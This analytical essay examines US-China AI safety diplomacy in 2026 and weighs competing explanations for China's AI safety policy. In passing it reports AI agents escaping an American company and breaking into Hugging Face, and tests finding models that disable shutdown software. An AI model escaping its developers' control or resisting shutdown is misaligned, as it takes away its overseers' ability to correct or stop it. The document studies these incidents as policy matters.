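The table separates what both governments put in writing about AI from what only one of them reported.

| Summit | In both governments' written statements | In one side's account only |
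|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13 to 15 May 2026 | Nothing | China: the leaders agreed to start a government dialogue. US officials, in interviews: a protocol on best practices |
| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a channel for incidents | China: Trump favored more cooperation on AI. US: both sides would say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No known agreement on military AI | China: AI must stay under human control. Bessent, in an interview: humans in military decisions |

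Four days after Trump left Beijing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails and that they were possible, but difficult "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from obtaining powerful models.

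Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had described a broader aim than Bessent's, a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent's aim would put more pressure on China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months.

At the New York talks before the second summit, American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information. They also planned to complain that Chinese companies had trained models on the output of American ones. Chinese officials repeatedly stressed how important the talks were and saw them as a major result of the coming summit, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive,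 sounded out Chinese officials on the American proposals.

On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said the talks would not cover controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

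The Chinese summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the American proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry gave the meeting a higher status by calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

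Hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, as quoted in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). According to China's account of their private talks, Trump said the two countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI". The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

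Closely matching written statements followed within two days, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

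Neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what a warning should contain, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In July, AI agents escaped from OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. If similar agents got into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would trace them to an American company and might suspect a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but American officials would have to admit that the company had lost control of its agents, and Chinese officials would have to believe them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned in May that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack.

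China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could also help in an AI accident, since military officers might be the first to respond if they mistook the accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed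 superintelligence, but they did not go into how to define it.

The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. His remarks appear to be the only public source for such an agreement.

Bessent also described it in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an officer ordered an attack by 200 drones that chose their own targets, the order would satisfy the second version but not the first. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted either. The nuclear statement of 2024 covered much less, but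 the White House published its wording.

### Who leads the dialogue and whether it has met

The two governments have met once for the dialogue, if the New York meeting counts. They apparently count it, since in September they called the November round the "next" exchange. That round was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

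Bessent leads for the United States, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This agenda is wider than the one he described in May, which was mainly about keeping models away from non-state actors. Bessent also wants each side to be able to send rapid warnings about serious incidents.

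Neither man runs an agency that tests AI models. According to the Asia Society analysis, Bessent has a small staff and the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. He Lifeng is responsible for finance and trade talks. Before the New York meeting, Reuters had named Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy, as another possible leader for the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

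The trade channel is useful for AI safety talks because the same officials meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But it also makes it easier for either government to exchange a promise on AI safety for concessions on unrelated issues, such as soybeans or rare earths, or to cancel an AI meeting during a tariff dispute.

### How the positions changed

In 2023 President Biden wanted talks on AI safety and China hesitated. In November 2026 Xi called for coordination, while Trump warned against regulation. Chinese officials have also asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Reuters quoted in September.

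Talks between two countries are a separate matter from global rules, so the two governments have not simply changed places. In 2024, China already wanted the United Nations to lead on AI, and the Biden administration avoided endorsing that idea. Trump has rejected global rules more bluntly, but he has accepted a dialogue with China. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same distinction in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

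China's position is less strict than Xi's speeches suggest. In early September China signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 agreement promoted by the United States that discourages new AI-specific regulations. That month Beijing also dismissed American calls to slow frontier development. Trump therefore had some basis for claiming that China wanted to leave AI alone, at least on limits to development.

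Beijing's attitude to the dialogue has changed the most, from reluctantly accepting a meeting in 2024 to treating one as a prize in 2026. One likely reason is fear of American hacking tools. Another is status, because a dialogue between "two AI superpowers", as Bessent called them, presents China as America's equal. China also risks little by calling for safety while Trump rejects any global limits that might bind Chinese companies.

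### Information, concessions or shared danger

Skeptics think China uses the talks to learn about its rival. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told reporters that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. She added that China often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. These diplomats could learn a lot about American policy and intentions, but they would be poorly suited to collecting technical secrets.

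Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Learning about a rival is therefore a normal benefit of talks and does not prove that either side is insincere.

Technical exchanges carry a more serious risk, because a country that learns how to test a model for hacking ability may also learn how to improve that ability. Sheehan acknowledges the problem but thinks the two sides could safely share fairly general information about their tests. He argues that Americans would benefit too, because Chinese laboratories test much less for frontier risks than American ones, and a dangerous Chinese model could harm people anywhere.

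China might also want concessions, above all on chips. It complained about export controls in Geneva, and Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot judge the safety of American models without access to them. In Washington that can sound like a request for the technology. But in 2026 the Americans excluded chip controls from the dialogue from the start, and Beijing agreed to it anyway. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Three days later Xi still called for cooperation on safety. This counts against the idea that China wants talks only as a way to get chips, although it may hope for better terms later.

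Some Americans want concessions as well. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for modest American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much. They propose that experts regularly share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Their plan would leave little to bargain over, but it would produce no commitments that either side could enforce.

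The argument that China and the United States face a shared danger is strongest in cybersecurity. Both countries depend on software full of undiscovered flaws, and more capable models in either country make those flaws easier to exploit. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that Chinese laboratories will eventually build a model like Mythos. By then other countries may have repaired their systems, and criminals may find more flaws to exploit in China.

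The two governments may not fear the same people. Sheehan suggested that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists using AI to make weapons. Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the Party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst case. If Sheehan is right, Beijing would be more interested in a hotline that could stop an accident from turning into a conflict than in Bessent's plan to keep models from non-state actors.

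Hart judges China's seriousness by whether technical experts take part in the talks. The Asia Society analysis names one to watch for, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing safety institute. The New York meeting was not encouraging by this test, but the named participants on both sides were trade and finance officials, so it is weak evidence about China specifically. The experts would also need permission to answer questions. If they asked about American tests but disclosed nothing about Chinese ones, that would closely fit Hart's suspicion.

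The incident channel could provide better evidence of Beijing's seriousness. A government that fears an accident would want to settle what triggers a warning, who answers at any hour and what happens next, while one that mainly wants the prestige of a dialogue can leave the word "incident" undefined. None of these details was public by mid-November. The most convincing evidence would be a warning from Beijing about a failure of a Chinese model before anyone else had noticed, because that would embarrass a Chinese company and reveal a weakness to a rival. Washington could show its seriousness in the same way. Either government might keep such a warning secret, so the absence of a public warning would not prove that the channel had failed.

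## Genuine concern or strategic signaling

Chinese officials who call for human control of AI may fear what the technology could do. They may also want to gain influence abroad or protect the Party's rule, and the experts who write many of the texts may want a bigger role for themselves. Measures adopted for different motives should differ in their timing, their audience and the sacrifices they required. The motive should also affect what China did once the US government turned away from safety in 2025.

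### Fear of the technology

The simplest argument is that officials mean what they say. An AI disaster could harm China wherever it began, and scientists the leadership trusts have warned that one is possible. A government that believes this has reason to prepare, whatever other countries do.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, argued to American readers in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) against the idea that the United States can neglect safety because China does. He cited the Politburo's AI session and the new emergency plan. He also noted that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 noncompliant AI products, and that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. These figures show that China regulates AI actively, but not that its regulators fear frontier models in particular, since most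 Chinese rules concern content, labels and data.

The history of Chinese scientists' warnings is better evidence. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traces them to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory and had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that, without countermeasures, machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people would "inevitably" lead to catastrophe. Gao had no foreign summit to prepare for at the time. In 2024, however, he still described such machines as a distant possibility.

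Some outside observers also see real concern. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong said both countries worry that the AI race could get out of control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

### Influence abroad

Beijing has reasons to make much the same statements about AI safety whether or not it believes them. China wants to catch up with the United States in AI, and warnings about risk are easy to make. They can make China look responsible, win it a place in discussions it might otherwise miss, and support its complaint that American chip controls obstruct cooperation.

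Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China in Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind and treats safety dialogues with Washington as a way to get technology. He cites Chinese complaints in Geneva about chips and China's record in arms control. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. China also never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

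This evidence is more relevant to whether China would keep a binding agreement than to whether its officials fear AI. McGuire himself expects that Beijing would negotiate more seriously if American AI looked dangerous enough. That assumes Chinese leaders respond to AI risks, at least when a rival's AI poses them.

Singer and colleagues make a milder version of the argument. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly as a "passport" to global discussions. Chinese state media are often open about the ambition. After Xi's Shanghai speech, China Today wrote in *From solo to symphony* (2026) that the question was no longer whether AI would reshape civilization "but who will write the score".

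### The Party's control

Another argument starts from the Party's fear of losing control over information. AI can produce persuasive text and video faster than censors can review it, and *anquan* covers political security as well as the prevention of accidents. When officials speak of safe AI, they may therefore mean AI that does not threaten the Party.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project makes this argument about the companies' Commitments. The content standard had been in preparation since February 2024, so the companies that signed in December knew what the state expected of a safe model. Colville adds that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion, so for anyone who accepts such a list, stricter Chinese "safety" rules could make the world less safe. Defenders of Chinese safety policy rarely address this point.

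An essay by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, supports Colville's reading. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, notes that Chen put political security first among six kinds of AI risk. Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

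Confidence in state control may also explain why some officials do not share Western fears. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. These measures would not stop an AI that had already copied itself to computers abroad.

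### Standing at home

Experts and agencies have their own reasons to promote AI safety. The state has not yet decided who should handle frontier risks, and whoever defines a new problem has a good chance of being asked to manage it. Recognition abroad can also raise a scientist's standing at home. Safety bodies and reports might therefore multiply even if top leaders cared little about them.

Sheehan observes that several parts of the state compete to lead AI governance, and that senior academics have more say in Chinese policy than technology executives do. In 2024 this competition produced the rival candidates for a national safety institute. According to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin publicly called for such an institute in July of that year so that China could join the growing international network.

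The World Internet Conference of November 2025, which the CAC organizes, shows the limits of such efforts. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report there by about 40 experts. They proposed international emergency rules under which countries would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of dangerous models. But *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

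People can benefit from a cause and still be sincere about it. Yao gained a national role from CnAISDA, but he had been warning about AI for years before the association existed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Audience | Cost | After the US turn of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | After new dangers or leaps in capability | Officials and laboratories at home, as well as foreigners | Limits on dangerous models, even profitable ones | Little effect; growth as models improve |
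| Influence | Around summits, or after other countries meet without China | Mainly foreign governments | Low | Growth abroad, if China wants the vacant role; decline, if it was imitating Washington |
| Control | After technology that spreads information in new ways | Chinese companies and officials | High for companies where information is at stake | Little effect |
| Standing | When titles, powers or budgets are open | Chinese leaders and foreign experts | Low for the state | Depends on whether leaders still want the experts' help |

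Different motives can lead to the same measures, so no single measure can show which motive is behind it. For example, a government seeking influence or standing might publish a bilingual document that requires no sacrifice, but so might a government afraid of AI's risks.

### Dates

| Measure | Nearest foreign event | Domestic occasion | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft algorithm rules, August 2021 | None | Crackdown on internet companies | Domestic |
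| Interim Measures, July 2023 | Release of ChatGPT, eight months earlier | None known | American technology, but not American policy |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Tighter US chip controls one day earlier; Bletchley summit two weeks later | Belt and Road Forum, which China hosted in Beijing for foreign leaders | International forum |
| Third Plenum sentence, July 2024 | Seoul summit two months earlier | Plenum held about every five years | Domestic |
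| Framework, September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | UN General Assembly meetings the following week in 2025 | Cybersecurity Week | Domestic |
| Commitments, December 2024 | Paris summit seven weeks later | None known | International, but weakly |
| CnAISDA, February 2025 | Paris summit; the institutes' network had met less than three months earlier | None known | International |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | US plan three days earlier | Annual Shanghai conference | Annual conference |
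| Companion chatbot rules, April 2026 | None | Reports of harm to children | Domestic |

Only the Initiative came out immediately after an American policy decision. Xi announced it at a forum China had planned well in advance, so officials could hardly have written it in response to that decision, though they might have sharpened its complaint about supply chains. CnAISDA is the clearest response to a US-led effort, because China launched it at the first global summit after the network met.

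The date of the Commitments is weaker evidence of strategic signaling than it looks. Four global AI summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026. The seven weeks before each add up to 28 of about 127 weeks, so a document released on a random day had a 22 percent chance of falling in one of those periods. A launch at the summit itself, like CnAISDA's, is much harder to attribute to chance.

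Chinese officials could have presented version 2.0 of the Framework at the United Nations in September 2025, a week after Cybersecurity Week. Sheehan and Singer note that officials instead used the UN meetings to introduce a proposal for spreading AI through other countries' economies, and they conclude that the Framework was mainly for Chinese agencies, standards bodies and developers. But version 2.0 also describes the first edition as a way to carry out Xi's international Initiative and build consensus among governments. The Cybersecurity Week schedule explains the publication date better than the Framework's purpose.

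On 14 September 2026, TC260 published version 3.0, with its warning about self-improving AI, and the Foreign Ministry used the word "fearmongering" when asked about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei had called for a global slowdown but also said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that Washington should keep its chip controls. The domestic and foreign messages are less contradictory than they seem, because Chinese officials could fear AI and still reject a plan meant to keep China behind.

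### Audiences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* in July 2026. The memo collects Chinese statements as signs of willingness to cooperate. In one from July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. But every government statement in the memo comes from an international event or a text for other governments. These statements show what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, which may or may not match what officials tell each other.

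Chinese-language texts for officials give more weight to political control, but they also discuss frontier risks. Chen's essay appeared in a journal linked to the CAC. The Party's study guide on the 2024 plenum listed risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not runaway AI. Yet soon after the plenum, a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. In January 2026, Xi spoke to the Politburo about losing control of future technologies. Officials would have had no reason to raise such dangers in these places if they raised them only to impress foreigners.

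Differences between versions of a text give mixed evidence. CnAISDA's stronger English wording on catastrophic risks fits the influence explanation, but the absence of such risks from the Action Plan fits it badly. A November 2025 government white paper on arms control warned about AI in connection with chemicals that have civilian and military uses, but not in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber risks. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted.

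Foreigners also read texts published in Chinese. American analysts were discussing a translation of Chen's essay within weeks, and he must have expected that. Private conversations may be more revealing. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that when he asked people involved in version 2.0 of the Framework about frontier risks, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. That sounds more like an unfinished policy debate than a message prepared for foreigners.

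### Costs

A measure's cost can reveal the motive behind it only if the cost falls within a certain range. Let *r* be the measure's benefit to China's reputation, *b* the value officials place on the resulting reduction in AI risk, and *c* the cost. A government that cares only about its reputation will adopt the measure if *r* is greater than *c*, while one that also fears the risk will adopt it if *r* + *b* is greater than *c*. If *r* is 2 and *b* is 3, both governments will adopt a measure that costs 1, and neither will adopt one that costs 10. If the measure costs between 2 and 5, only the government that fears the risk will adopt it.

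CnAISDA and the Action Plan required so little commitment that an indifferent government could have produced them. A halt to frontier development would require far more. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty. Chinese policy advisers often repeat the Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Officials who believe this would reject a pause even if they were seriously worried about frontier models.

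Moderately burdensome measures are the most informative about how seriously Chinese regulators take AI's dangers, and their record on these measures is evidence against strong fear. They have not yet added weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown to the tests that chatbots must pass, or set up the register of powerful systems that TC260 proposed in 2024. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of these dangers well, which partly excuses the gaps in testing. But it does not explain the missing register, which would only require companies to report what they have built.

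The control explanation accounts much better for the burden on companies. They have rewritten, delayed and closed products to meet rules on content and AI companions, and foreign governments gave Beijing little credit for it. Political compliance may even have crowded out other safety work. Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories do less voluntary testing for frontier risks partly because they already have so many obligations to regulators. Lee similarly argues that a developer who could lose the business over a politically sensitive answer has little attention left for a distant catastrophe.

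Zhipu and Moonshot made moderate sacrifices in 2026, when one delayed the release of a model's weights and the other reduced a model's hacking ability. These choices show that some Chinese companies take misuse seriously, but they do not show what the state would have required.

### After the American turn of 2025

Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind much of his predecessor's AI safety policy. The founding director of the American safety institute soon resigned. The United States had also promised $11 million to the international network of institutes, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the administration largely dismantled. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that China could partly fill the resulting gap in leadership.

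China continued its own AI safety work. The Politburo discussed AI risks in April, CnAISDA held its large plenary in July, Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the same day, and TC260 expanded the Framework in September. If China had simply been imitating Washington, this work should have faded. The four steps are consistent with a bid for the role Washington left vacant, especially since two of them took place at an international conference.

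This result has two weaknesses. CnAISDA and the emergency plan came too soon after the inauguration to be responses to it, so part of the growth was already under way. DeepSeek also released R1 on inauguration day, 20 January 2025, so Chinese leaders had much more capable models at home just as their rival became less active in safety diplomacy. Singer and colleagues point out that dangers on China's own internet would probably trouble its leaders more than those from foreign products that most citizens cannot use. Fear of these dangers could therefore also explain growth after January 2025, for a reason unrelated to Trump.

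The growth was also uneven. In the same year, the State Council dropped the AI law from its legislative plan, and the premier's annual report promoted AI without addressing its safety. Guidance, institutions and diplomacy grew, but these do not restrict companies much. This pattern is more consistent with a bid for influence than with fear of AI.

The events of 2026 provide a second, rougher test of Beijing's motives. After Mythos, the Trump administration expanded its testing of frontier models and agreed to talk to China about risks. If Beijing had only wanted to fill a role Washington had left empty, it should then have lost some interest. Instead, TC260 published a more alarming Framework and Chinese officials sought the dialogue. But Trump still rejected global rules, so China could still act as their main defender.

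### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on AI safety that can be cited as evidence for each of the four explanations. In it, CAICT accepted that artificial general intelligence might develop self-awareness and escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority.

CAICT ranked risks by how severe and likely the harm would be and how mature the technology is. It rated loss of control as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology as immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because, though less severe, they are likely and involve mature technology. CAICT reserved high priority for severe risks that appear in current systems, but did not name any.

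The choice of method affects the ranking. Suppose data leaks are certain and do 1 billion yuan of damage a year, while loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would do 100 trillion yuan of damage. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected annual loss of 1 billion yuan for leaks and 10 billion for loss of control, so loss of control should come first. CAICT's third factor lowers it again, and comes close to counting the same doubt twice, because immature technology is the main reason to think the danger unlikely. An agency deciding what to inspect this year might still prefer CAICT's ranking, since it cannot test a system that nobody has built.

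People who see real concern can argue that an institute seeking only foreign approval would have ranked the risk higher than CAICT did. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. ChinAI found that CAICT's 2025 research on safety governance draws on German and American work and lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of advanced models.

Skeptics like McGuire can reply that the report confirms their account of Chinese priorities, because nobody gives up an advantage to avoid a medium-to-low risk. The report, CAICT's main one, also omitted chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. This omission invites suspicion because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those dangers to an international audience at the Shanghai conference that July.

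Another passage supports Colville's argument. In it, CAICT notes that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The standing explanation also fits. CAICT does not sell certification for superintelligence safety, but it does test coding models, and it published those results on the same day.

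The report is therefore better evidence of what CAICT thought than of why it thought so. It rules out both the claim that Chinese government experts are unaware of loss of control and the claim that they consider it urgent.

CAICT's ranking, which gives loss of control medium-to-low priority because the technology is immature, could also change. In 2026 agents escaped from an American company, and tests found Chinese models disabling shutdown software. By CAICT's own method, both the likelihood of the risk and the maturity of the technology should now score higher, so immaturity would no longer justify the same priority in its next ranking. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026, and AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported in September that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's biggest concerns.

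### How a signal can bind

The four motives can coexist because different people act on them. A scientist may write a warning out of fear, and an institute may promote it to gain a role. The Foreign Ministry may then quote it to win support, and the CAC may use it to justify closer supervision of companies. Fear and control also overlap because, as Sheehan and Singer remark, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too.

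A safety measure can be sincere even when it is self-interested. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to reduce AI risks when it considers this essential to its own security, regardless of what the other does. If China tested its models only to protect itself, it would still make them safer for everyone else.

Even an empty promise can later restrict the government that made it. A science ministry committee called for human control of AI in 2021, and the demand passed into Xi's international Initiative in 2023 and then into the principles of the Framework in 2025. If a regulator now proposed a mandatory test of whether models accept a shutdown order, an industry official who objected would have to argue against words that Xi has used in public. Foreign diplomats can also quote those words to Beijing.

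A promise's effect depends on how specific it is. "Human control" is so broad that officials could satisfy it by putting a Party committee in every laboratory. A published limit on a specific AI capability would be much harder to reinterpret, but China has not set one. A concrete promise can become a requirement, as when labeling AI-generated content went from guidance to obligation in about a year.

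### How much rivalry explains

Rivalry best explains China's international measures. China would have had little need for CnAISDA if a foreign network had not been meeting without China, and WAICO makes most sense as an alternative to institutions in which Western countries have more influence. Rivalry also helps explain why China has limited regulation at home, for example by softening its chatbot rules, postponing its AI law and refusing to slow frontier development.

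The binding rules had mainly domestic causes, and rivalry alone does not explain changes in their strictness. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged both China's technology and its economy. When regulators softened the chatbot rules in 2023, they were worried about both an American lead and economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

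The Framework falls in between. Its timing and main audience are domestic, but its content draws on an international debate and on the behavior of American models. In a 2024 interview with the China Media Project, Sheehan said that Chinese leaders had stopped treating AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion and now saw it as a matter of national power and geopolitical position. If so, even a document for domestic use may have a foreign purpose, and nobody can cleanly separate the domestic motives from the foreign ones.

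No one can observe how China would regulate AI without an American rival, but its treatment of the internet is the closest substitute. Sheehan described a pattern on ChinaTalk in which the Party first controls a technology's political effects, then uses it for growth, and finally deals with wider social harm. Officials tightened control of social media from about 2012, promoted "Internet Plus" a few years later, and then turned to privacy, monopolies and the power of the big platforms. AI policy has followed a similar order, from the content rules of 2021 to 2023, through AI Plus, to the companion rules of 2026. This suggests that China would have regulated chatbots in roughly this way even without the rivalry. The comparison cannot show whether officials would have written about loss of control without American models to worry about, because the internet never posed that danger.
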